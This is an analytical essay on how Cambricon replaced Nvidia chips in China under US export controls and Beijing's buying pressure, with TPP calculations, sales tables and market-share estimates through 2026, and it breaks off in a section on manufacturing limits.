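# Cambricon as a domestic substitute for Nvidia under US AI chip export controls

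## Cambricon and the US export rules of 2022 to 2025

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors for training and running AI models. It is listed in Shanghai and partly owned by the Chinese state. It lost money every year until 2025. Chinese companies now buy its products instead of those from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. Nvidia's business in China shrank over the same period, largely because of export controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them. The controls are an example of compute governance, which means influencing AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing hardware.

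### The company up to 2023

Cambricon began as a research project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body. From 2008 a team there worked on a brain-inspired processor for deep learning, and the Academy set aside 10 million yuan for it. Two brothers on the team, Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, turned the project into a company in March 2016 and kept the project's name, which comes from the Cambrian explosion. Chen Yunji soon went back to academic work, while Chen Tianshi still runs the company.

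Cambricon's big early customer was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Cambricon lost much of its revenue when Huawei switched to chips from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. The company's listing in Shanghai in July 2020 raised $369 million, and the shares rose to 230% above their issue price, which made it worth about $12 billion. By September 2023 the price had fallen to half the issue price, and early backers, including Alibaba and a state investment fund, had sold their holdings. Cambricon had also laid off half the staff of its self-driving chip unit. In 2023 it made a loss for the seventh year in a row, and it depended heavily on customers with government ties. Cambricon was therefore struggling when the first US rules took effect, and its rapid growth came later.

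Like Nvidia, Cambricon designs chips but owns no factory to make them. It pays contract manufacturers to do that, so it can sell only as many chips as they will make for it.

### What the chips do and how to count them

Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. It can run on far fewer chips, and memory is often the bottleneck because the chip has to read the weights repeatedly as it produces text.

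High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, matters because most advanced AI chips would sit idle waiting for data without it. Yield, the share of a manufacturer's finished chips that work, also matters. At a yield of 40%, a factory needs two and a half times as much silicon per usable chip as it would at 100%.

Domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign chips with Chinese ones, can be measured by money spent, chips shipped or computing power delivered. These measures can give very different results. If a buyer replaces 100 Nvidia chips with 100 Chinese chips that are each a third as fast and cost half as much, it has replaced all of the chips but only a third of the computing power, and its spending on domestic chips is half of what it used to pay Nvidia. To add up chips of different speeds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit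 is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), to limit China's access to advanced computing for weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance. The rule added entry 3A090 to the US control list and required a licence to export any chip covered by that entry to China. BIS reviewed nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, so exporters could expect a refusal.

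A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to volatile memory.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), came to 4,800 or more when multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 at 16 bits both give 4,800.

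The rule covered Nvidia's A100 by a small margin. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the chip at 624 TOPS for 8-bit integers, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length. Its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have set the limits just low enough to include this chip. The newer H100 was well above both limits.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by getting below one of them. It slowed the links between chips to 400 GB/s in the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China, and had no reason to slow the processors. Slower links are a real handicap in a training cluster of thousands of chips, but they matter much less for inference on a handful.

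Chinese companies bought the reduced chips in large numbers. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an analyst's note on the 2023 restrictions, cites an August 2023 Financial Times report that Baidu and other Chinese internet companies had ordered up to $5 billion of them. It also gives China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue as 20% to 25%. In 2023, Chinese buyers could therefore still get most of what Nvidia made, and had little reason to try Cambricon.

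### The October 2023 rule and the TPP formula

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it was dropping link speed as a criterion, so processing speed alone could now bring a chip under control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around link speed. Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the A800 and H800 would need licences, along with the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

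The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the old speed measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tidier formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets by convention count each step as two operations. In practice, one can therefore multiply the data sheet's TOPS figure, or TFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part, by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

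There is one trap. Nvidia's headline figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips part of the work because many of the numbers are zero. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, with nothing skipped. The data sheet from Nvidia gives the H100, in its SXM version for large servers, 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity, and a footnote in an earlier edition, Nvidia (2024), explains that the figures are half as high without it. The sum for the H100 is then:

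3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 TFLOPS; 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

That is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. The 16-bit figures lead to the same result. Anyone who forgot to halve would get 31,664.

BIS also added limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The density limits cover small, efficient chips that each stay under 4,800 TPP but that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

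### How the H20 passed

Nvidia's answer was the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 at 16 bits. Both come to the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports a density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. The article labels the unit as TFLOPS per die, which cannot be right, but the numbers fit TPP per square millimetre because dividing each chip's TPP by its density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both. The rule controls any data-centre chip that meets at least one of four conditions.

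| Condition in the October 2023 rule | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Met | Not met |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Met | Not met: density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Outside the range | Not met: TPP 32 points short |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Outside the range | Not met: density 0.3 short |

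The H20 avoids the third condition by little more than 1%. It avoids the fourth because its die is large. With the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, it would have reached a density of 3.2 and needed a licence, or at least a notice to BIS under a new exception. Nvidia kept the large H100 die and, according to Wccftech, ran it with 41% fewer cores than the top H100 configuration. Silicon that does no computing still counts as area, so it lowered the chip's density and helped it to pass.

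SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that the design sat right on the limits, and expected mass production within a month. TweakTown later put mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

By the BIS measure an H100 is 6.7 times as fast as an H20, and the H20 was largely a poor substitute for it in training. The H20 compares much better at inference, because BIS had set no limit on memory and no longer limited link speed. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's data sheet lists 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. The H20's links run at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100's, whereas the A800's ran at 400 GB/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. SemiAnalysis calculated that the H20 would outperform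 the H100 by more than 20% at inference with large language models. Its 19% advantage in memory speed would account for most of that.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20's TPP had not changed. Nvidia's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2025) gives the government's reason as the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped link bandwidth as a criterion in 2023, and the new requirement restored it and added memory bandwidth. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported for Reuters that AMD's MI308, a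 comparable chip, now needed a licence too.

Nvidia (2025) recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending 27 April, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The US government granted some export licences that August. Sales under those licences brought in about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and by then the Chinese government was also discouraging purchases.

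### The Entity Listing of December 2022

Cambricon had meanwhile been placed on the Entity List, which names organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence, whereas the chip rules restrict products regardless of who in China wants to buy them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), in force from 16 December 2022, added ten companies with Cambricon in their names, including the parent, along with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The stated reason was that they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation. The notice describes the group as AI chip businesses that either support the Chinese military or have close ties to organisations that do, but it gives no evidence specific to Cambricon.

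Cambricon, as a chip designer, could perhaps have survived a licence requirement for American goods alone, but BIS also imposed a more serious restriction. It gave the Cambricon companies a "footnote 4" designation, which brings in the foreign direct product rule. *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), a bulletin from the law firm Thompson Hine, explains that this restricts access to items from other countries as well. The rule covers foreign-made goods that are the product of certain American technology or software, including goods from factories that rely on American equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on such equipment, so a manufacturer in Taiwan, for example, would need a US licence to make Cambricon's chips, and the licensing policy was again a presumption of denial.

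After the listing, Cambricon could still design chips and sell them to Chinese customers, but it lost dependable access to the foreign factories that could make them on the most advanced processes. This made its products less competitive. It was left with manufacturers inside China, chiefly SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. The October 2022 rule had restricted these manufacturers too, by limiting the export of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

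The same US policy thus restricted Cambricon's supply and removed its competitor, Nvidia, but removing Nvidia took longer. The supply restriction came in December 2022, when Nvidia could still sell the A800, and it was later able to sell the H800 and H20. The controls blocked Nvidia's chips in stages and did not reach the H20 until April 2025. For more than two years, Cambricon therefore bore most of the harm from the controls and got only part of the benefit.

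In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered public comments on its export controls. In one, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about an unlevel playing field and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

Some, including Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the matter, say that shutting Nvidia out of China has helped create a rival. Others say the controls still keep Chinese computing power far below American levels.

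## Whether Washington or Beijing sent buyers to Cambricon

US export controls are only one possible reason Chinese companies bought Cambricon's chips. Beijing has also pressed them to buy domestic chips, and demand for AI computing has grown so fast that almost any supplier with working chips could have sold them. The complaint that the controls created a rival to Nvidia assumes that buyers chose Cambricon because Washington banned the alternative.

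If the US bans were the main reason buyers turned to Cambricon, its sales should have jumped soon after Nvidia's chips left the market. If Beijing's pressure mattered most, Nvidia should have trouble selling in China even when Washington allows it. If general demand mattered most, Nvidia's Chinese sales should have grown along with everyone else's. These causes can also work together. Supply complicates every comparison, because a chip shortage may keep a quarter's sales flat even when demand is strong.

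### Sales beside the dates of the rules

The annual figures come from two company filings, 寒武纪's *2024年年度报告* (2025) and 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026) (寒武纪 is Cambricon's Chinese name).

| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) | US rules on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 729 | −1,256 | October: first rule covers the A100 and H100 |
| 2023 | 709 | −848 | October: second rule covers the A800 and H800 |
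| 2024 | 1,174 | −452 | H20 on sale without a licence |
| 2025 | 6,497 | 2,059 | April: H20 needs a licence |

Cambricon's revenue fell slightly in the year after the first rule. It stayed low after the second, at only 185 million yuan in the first nine months of 2024. Cambricon then took in 989 million yuan in the last three months, 84% of the year's total. It reported a profit for that quarter, but without one-off gains it would have made a small loss.

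Figures for the quarters since then are below. Those for 2026 come from 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the latest quarterly filing, and *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), a report on the filing in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) | Events |
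|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 989 | 272 | H20 still on sale |
| Q1 2025 | 1,111 | 355 | H20 still on sale |
| Q2 2025 | 1,769 | 683 | US requires a licence for the H20 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,727 | 567 | Beijing questions Nvidia about the H20 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,890 | 455 | Reports of a foreign-chip ban in state-funded data centres |
| Q1 2026 | 2,885 | 1,013 | US opens case-by-case licensing for the H200 |
| Q2 2026 | 3,111 | 1,298 | Report that the US has approved ten H200 buyers |
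| Q3 2026 | 3,531 | 1,404 | Report that Beijing will allow limited H200 purchases |

The April 2025 licence requirement coincided with a 59% jump in Cambricon's sales in one quarter. But the surge had started two quarters earlier, when Chinese companies could still buy the H20 and were buying billions of dollars' worth, so a lack of alternatives to Cambricon cannot explain how it began. Earlier US bans may still have contributed. Buyers had watched Washington ban the A100 and then the A800, could guess what would happen to the H20, and plausibly wanted a second supplier as insurance, though sales figures cannot confirm this.

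The weak sales of 2023 also don't prove that nobody wanted Cambricon's chips, because the Entity Listing of December 2022 had just cut off its dependable access to foreign factories and it may have had little to sell. Its cash flow is a clue to when this changed. In the third quarter of 2024, Cambricon's operations used up 1.18 billion yuan on revenue of only 121 million, and the company attributes that year's larger cash outflow to higher spending on purchases. It was probably stocking up for orders that it already had or expected by the summer of 2024.

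### Slower growth in 2026

Growth has slowed since. Revenue was about 160% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, 76% higher in the second and 104% higher in the third. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, cites supply constraints and domestic competition. Cambricon's target for 2026 to 2028 is at least 100 billion yuan of revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. To meet it after the first nine months, the company needs about 10 billion yuan a quarter, nearly three times its best quarter so far.

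Inventory has grown faster than sales, rising from 4.94 billion yuan in December 2025 to 11.66 billion in September 2026. Operating cash flow was −84 million yuan in the third quarter and only 228 million over the first nine months, compared with a nine-month net profit of 3.71 billion.

Cambricon's growing stockpile more likely means that the company is buying materials while it can get them than that buyers are losing interest, because its advance payments to suppliers quadrupled over the same nine months. 凤凰网财经's *寒武纪前三季度净利37.15亿元，经营现金流仅2.28亿元，存货116.65亿元激增136%* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese financial news site, quotes a broker who sees the prepayments as a way to secure capacity while memory is scarce. However, the article also reports that Cambricon wrote off 502 million yuan, mostly on inventory, up from 87 million a year earlier, and explained that some of its raw materials were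 ageing. If supply is still the main limit, Cambricon's revenue understates the demand for its chips.

### How much general demand explains

Cambricon credits its growth in 2025 to rising demand for AI computing and to the quality of its products. In *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, Yeo and Li (2025) link it to the boom that followed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and to official encouragement to buy Chinese technology. But DeepSeek's best-known model came out in January 2025, so it cannot have started a surge that was already under way in the last quarter of 2024.

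Cambricon's domestic competitors have grown too. 中国证券报 reports that in the first nine months of 2026, revenue rose 58% at Hygon, a larger Chinese chip designer, while MetaX, a smaller one, expected growth of 106% to 151%. Cambricon's 107% growth is therefore not unusual for the industry, which makes explanations based on its own merits look weaker.

Yet Nvidia did not benefit from this demand, even though most of these buyers had preferred its chips. Its H20 sales in China nearly ended after April 2025. Demand can explain why there was so much money to spend on AI chips in China, but not why so much of it went to Chinese companies. The actions of either Washington or Beijing must be part of that explanation.

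Direct state funding explains little of Cambricon's growth. The company booked 270 million yuan in government grants as one-off gains in 2022 and 263 million in 2025, while its revenue grew ninefold. If Beijing drove that growth, it did so by influencing customers.

### Who the customers are

Cambricon has very few major buyers. Its five largest customers accounted for 92% of sales in 2023, 95% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. Nearly all its revenue comes from China; sales abroad in 2025 were about 67,000 yuan. Cambricon's 2025 report gives the amounts the five customers bought but not their names. The largest bought 1.70 billion yuan of goods, or 26% of the total, and the second largest bought 1.40 billion. Four of the five were new customers that year.

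Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, reports even greater concentration in the first half of 2025, with 94% of revenue from five customers and roughly 80% from one. He adds that Chinese media identify ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the dominant buyer. The 80% figure cannot be right for a single direct customer, because it would mean purchases of 2.30 billion yuan in six months. The largest customer bought only 1.70 billion yuan in the whole year, which limits its share of first-half revenue to at most 59%. Peddie's figures may be from 2024, when the five largest customers accounted for almost 95% of revenue.

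ByteDance could still be the main user of the chips. Cambricon also sells to server makers, and a company that buys through several of them would not show up as one customer. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, also mentions reported deals with ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business. Both are private companies, so government procurement rules do not bind them directly. Either a shortage of Nvidia's chips or informal pressure must have moved them.

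Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, reports some evidence on a wider group of buyers, from a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. The executives put the domestic share of their AI accelerator budgets at 30% in July 2026 and 46% for the following 12 months.

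The sample is small and the higher figure is a plan, but foreign chips still took 70% of these budgets more than a year after the H20 licence requirement. The survey does not separate the two governments' influence either. Gao mentions both that the H20 is getting harder to find and that Beijing has urged companies not to use it.

### What Beijing told buyers to do

Beijing has published little about its pressure on buyers. Most of the evidence comes from Bloomberg, Reuters and Financial Times reports that relied on unnamed sources. The dates below for these reports are publication dates, and the pressure may have begun earlier.

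| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2024 | Regulators discourage companies from buying the H20, without banning it | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 31 July 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | Official statement |
| 12 August 2025 | Authorities advise companies against using the H20, especially for government work | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
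| 17 September 2025 | The regulator tells large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| 4 November 2025 | Local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| 5 November 2025 | New data centres with state funding may use only domestic AI chips | Reuters, unnamed sources |
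| December 2025 | A government procurement list includes AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon | Financial Times, unnamed sources |

The summons, the only official document here, concerned security rather than purchasing. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any "backdoor" for remote access or control.

The electricity subsidies compensate data centres that switch to domestic chips, which MERICS notes are less energy-efficient and so need more power to do the same work. The procurement list affects public buyers, and Peddie confirms that Nvidia was absent from it in early 2026. Beijing has since gone further. Gao cites a Bloomberg report of a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips.

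The timing of the September 2024 report fits Cambricon's sales better than that of any US rule. The report came out days before the quarter in which revenue rose eightfold. But data-centre operators do not normally switch suppliers in a few days, and Cambricon had been spending heavily on purchases since at least July. Either the guidance had been circulating for some months before the report, or buyers were turning to Cambricon for other reasons as well.

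The effect of the later measures is harder to see in Cambricon's revenue, which rose by only 7% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, when most of the reports in the table appeared. Revenue then rose by 53% in the first quarter of 2026. That could be a delayed response to Beijing's instructions, or Cambricon may have received more chips from the factory.

### The H200 as a test

For most of this period both governments pushed buyers toward Cambricon, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. The H200, a full-specification chip much better than the H20, is the exception. From January 2026 Washington was willing to let it into China, and Chinese companies wanted it.

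The US permitted the sales case by case and subject to security requirements, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. It charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Most of the chips then got stuck on the Chinese side. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people in another Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Demand was strong, and one source put the price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China at more than 6 million yuan,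 about three times the price a year earlier.

The American conditions also do not explain the stockpile well. They may have reduced the number of chips Nvidia could sell, but the chips already in Hong Kong, which had presumably cleared the licence and the tariff, still lacked permission from Beijing.

Beijing seems to have been rationing the H200 rather than banning it. The same story cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This division makes sense if the aim is to build up domestic suppliers with the least harm to Chinese AI, because weaker chips are less of a handicap for inference than for training.

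On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, and its forecast included no further sales. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The stockpile in Hong Kong may well be the cause, but Nvidia has not confirmed that.

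The episode is good evidence that by 2026 Beijing was keeping out large numbers of chips that Washington had licensed and Chinese companies wanted. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministries did not comment, but Kress confirmed at least that the trade stopped. Lifting a US ban therefore no longer returns the market to Nvidia. Cambricon had its three best quarters while the licensing policy was in force.

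An H200 held back did not necessarily become a sale for Cambricon, because buyers could also turn to Huawei, the unofficial market or another Nvidia product. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules.

The H200 episode is also weak evidence about the years before 2025. Chinese companies bought the A800 and H800 in bulk in 2023, and the earliest report cited above of Beijing discouraging such purchases dates from September 2024. In 2026 Beijing could turn away good chips because domestic suppliers had chips to sell, which was much less true in 2022. Beijing was also responding in part to US policy. Yeo and Li report that by August 2025 the Chinese authorities were urging local agencies to use domestic chips partly because they could not tell what the US would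 restrict next. Without the export controls, Beijing might have had much less reason to push buyers towards Cambricon, and it would have been asking them to give up Nvidia's best products instead of the H20.

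## How much Nvidia computing power Cambricon has replaced

Chinese companies supplied about two fifths of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, but those chips provided much less computing power than Nvidia could have supplied with its best products. Cambricon's share was small by every measure.

### Market shares

Evidence that substitution has worked usually comes from the market research firm IDC. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, reports IDC's count of about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them (55%), Chinese companies 1.65 million (41%) and AMD 160,000 (4%). Of the Chinese companies, Huawei shipped 812,000 and Cambricon about 116,000. According to MarketScale, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the company's share was roughly 95% before the export controls.

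Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market is forecast to fall much further in 2026. Bernstein, an investment research firm, put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and 54% in 2025, and expected 8% in 2026, with Huawei at about 50%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). MarketScale also cites Bernstein but gives 40% for 2025, perhaps from a later revision. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects foreign suppliers' combined share of the AI server market to drop from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). IDC puts the foreign share in 2025 at 59%, so the two firms are almost certainly measuring different things.

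IDC's count also seems to include many cards that are not high-end AI accelerators. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the US imposed the licence requirement, or about 400,000 chips at $11,400 each, the average 2025 price assumed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chip sales. So most of IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards were probably something else, such as workstation cards. The Chinese total seems just as mixed. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025.

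The case for substitution is still strong if one compares Chinese chips with the H20. Epoch AI cites an analysts' estimate that about 1 million H20s were shipped in 2024. By TPP, the speed measure in the US rules, an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100, so these chips came to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2025 is 530,000, so on paper Huawei alone has more than made up for the H20's processing speed. But it relied partly on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, cited in a separate Epoch AI study, found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and South Korean memory.

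Cambricon's own share varies with the total it is compared with:

| Measure | Cambricon | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made AI chips sold in China, 2025 | 116,000 | 1.65 million | 7% |
| All AI chips sold in China, 2025 | 116,000 | 4 million | 3% |
| Spending on AI chips in China, 2026 (rough estimate) | $2 billion | $24 billion | 8% |

Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology site. The last row assumes that this is the 50% market share Bernstein forecast for Huawei, and that Bernstein measured share by revenue. The whole market would then be worth about $24 billion. Cambricon's revenue would be about $2 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third.

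### The Siyuan 590 and 690

Nearly all of Cambricon's revenue since 2024 has come from one chip, the Siyuan 590. Public figures for its speed differ. Epoch AI uses 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,096. Bernstein put the TPP at 4,493. A slide reportedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder Chen Yunji lists 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 5,520.

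| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 590 | 4,096 to 5,520 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 80 GB | No dependable figure |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 80 GB (larger version) | 2.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The Siyuan 590 is roughly as fast as the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, and about twice as fast as the H20. The H200 is three to four times as fast as the 590. The missing figure for the 590's memory bandwidth matters a lot for inference. If the 590 reads its memory no faster than the A100 does, the H20 could well be the better chip for running large language models, despite its slower processor.

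TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates that the 590 performs only 15% to 20% better than the 2021 Siyuan 290. SMIC makes the 590 with a process comparable to the one TSMC used for the 290, so the improvement had to come from newer memory and extra computing units.

The Siyuan 690 is supposed to be Cambricon's next chip, but TrendForce reported in December 2025 that it was still in testing and that mass production might slip to the second half of 2026. Without dependable specifications, any comparison with the H20 or H200 would be guesswork.

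Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025. If each is counted as 0.26 of an H100, they equal about 29,000 H100s, or a fifth of the computing power of the H20s shipped in 2024. Using the highest figure for the 590's speed, the share would be a quarter. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 had about 20 times the computing power of everything Cambricon sold in 2025.

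### Price, volume and the 500,000-chip target

Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes. The company's revenue gives a rough idea of its progress, given a price per chip. Two figures for its 2025 sales volume are in circulation, IDC's 116,000 and a higher one of 142,000 whose origin is unclear. With 2025 revenue of about 6.5 billion yuan, they give these average prices:

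6.5 billion ÷ 116,000 = about 56,000 yuan

6.5 billion ÷ 142,000 = about 45,800 yuan

Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 9.526 billion yuan. If prices have not changed, Cambricon sold this many chips:

9.526 billion ÷ 56,000 = about 170,000

9.526 billion ÷ 45,800 = about 208,000

If the fourth quarter matched the third, the full-year total would be between 233,000 and 285,000 chips, about half of the 500,000 target. To reach the target at these prices, Cambricon would need a fourth quarter four to five times as large as its best quarter so far.

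The calculation assumes that all of Cambricon's revenue comes from AI chips. This is nearly true, since its cloud segment, which sells AI chips and servers built around them, brought in 99.7% of revenue in 2024. Some of that money pays for other server parts, so the true price of a chip is probably a little lower than calculated.

Epoch AI's model is a useful check because it starts from Cambricon's annual report. The company disclosed making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436, so there is little reason to use the 142,000 figure. Epoch AI then subtracts about 7,200 small, cheap chips for use outside data centres and calculates a price of 58,760 yuan for the 590. At that price, nine-month sales in 2026 come to about 162,000 chips.

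Cambricon sold about 13,900 more chips in 2024 than it made. Epoch AI's model treats all of these as small chips, which is doubtful because some could have been older data-centre products from stock. Any error would hardly matter for 2025, since the price would be only 6% lower even if every chip sold that year had been a 590.

Price changes since 2025 are a bigger worry. Epoch AI finds that the average price of a 590 rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, and suggests that ByteDance had received a steep discount as the first large buyer. Another rise of that size would cut the nine-month estimate to about 129,000 chips. A large price cut, which would raise the estimate, seems unlikely. Gross margin was near 55% in the first half of 2026, according to *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026). *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Cambricon described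 the margin in October as high and stable.

The target of 500,000 chips is also less ambitious than it looks, because only up to 300,000 were to be Siyuan 590s and 690s. If the other 200,000 sold for about 470 yuan each, the price Epoch AI infers for Cambricon's small chips, they would add less than 100 million yuan to revenue. Revenue therefore cannot rule out that Cambricon will reach 500,000. It is a better test of whether Cambricon will make 300,000 590s and 690s. At Epoch AI's price for those chips, Cambricon is on course for about 222,000, or three quarters of the 300,000.

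The price also helps explain why Chinese companies buy these chips. Buyers pay 58,760 yuan for 0.26 of an H100, or about 226,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. An H200 in mainland China cost more than 750,000 yuan in November 2026, though that includes its share of the server. Cambricon would struggle to compete outside China, where Nvidia's chips of that generation averaged roughly $25,000 (about 170,000 yuan).

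### What limits Cambricon's output

Cambricon depends on SMIC's N+2 process, which is roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre process TSMC used for the A100. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns in one exposure, so it uses older machines and builds up each pattern in several exposures. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

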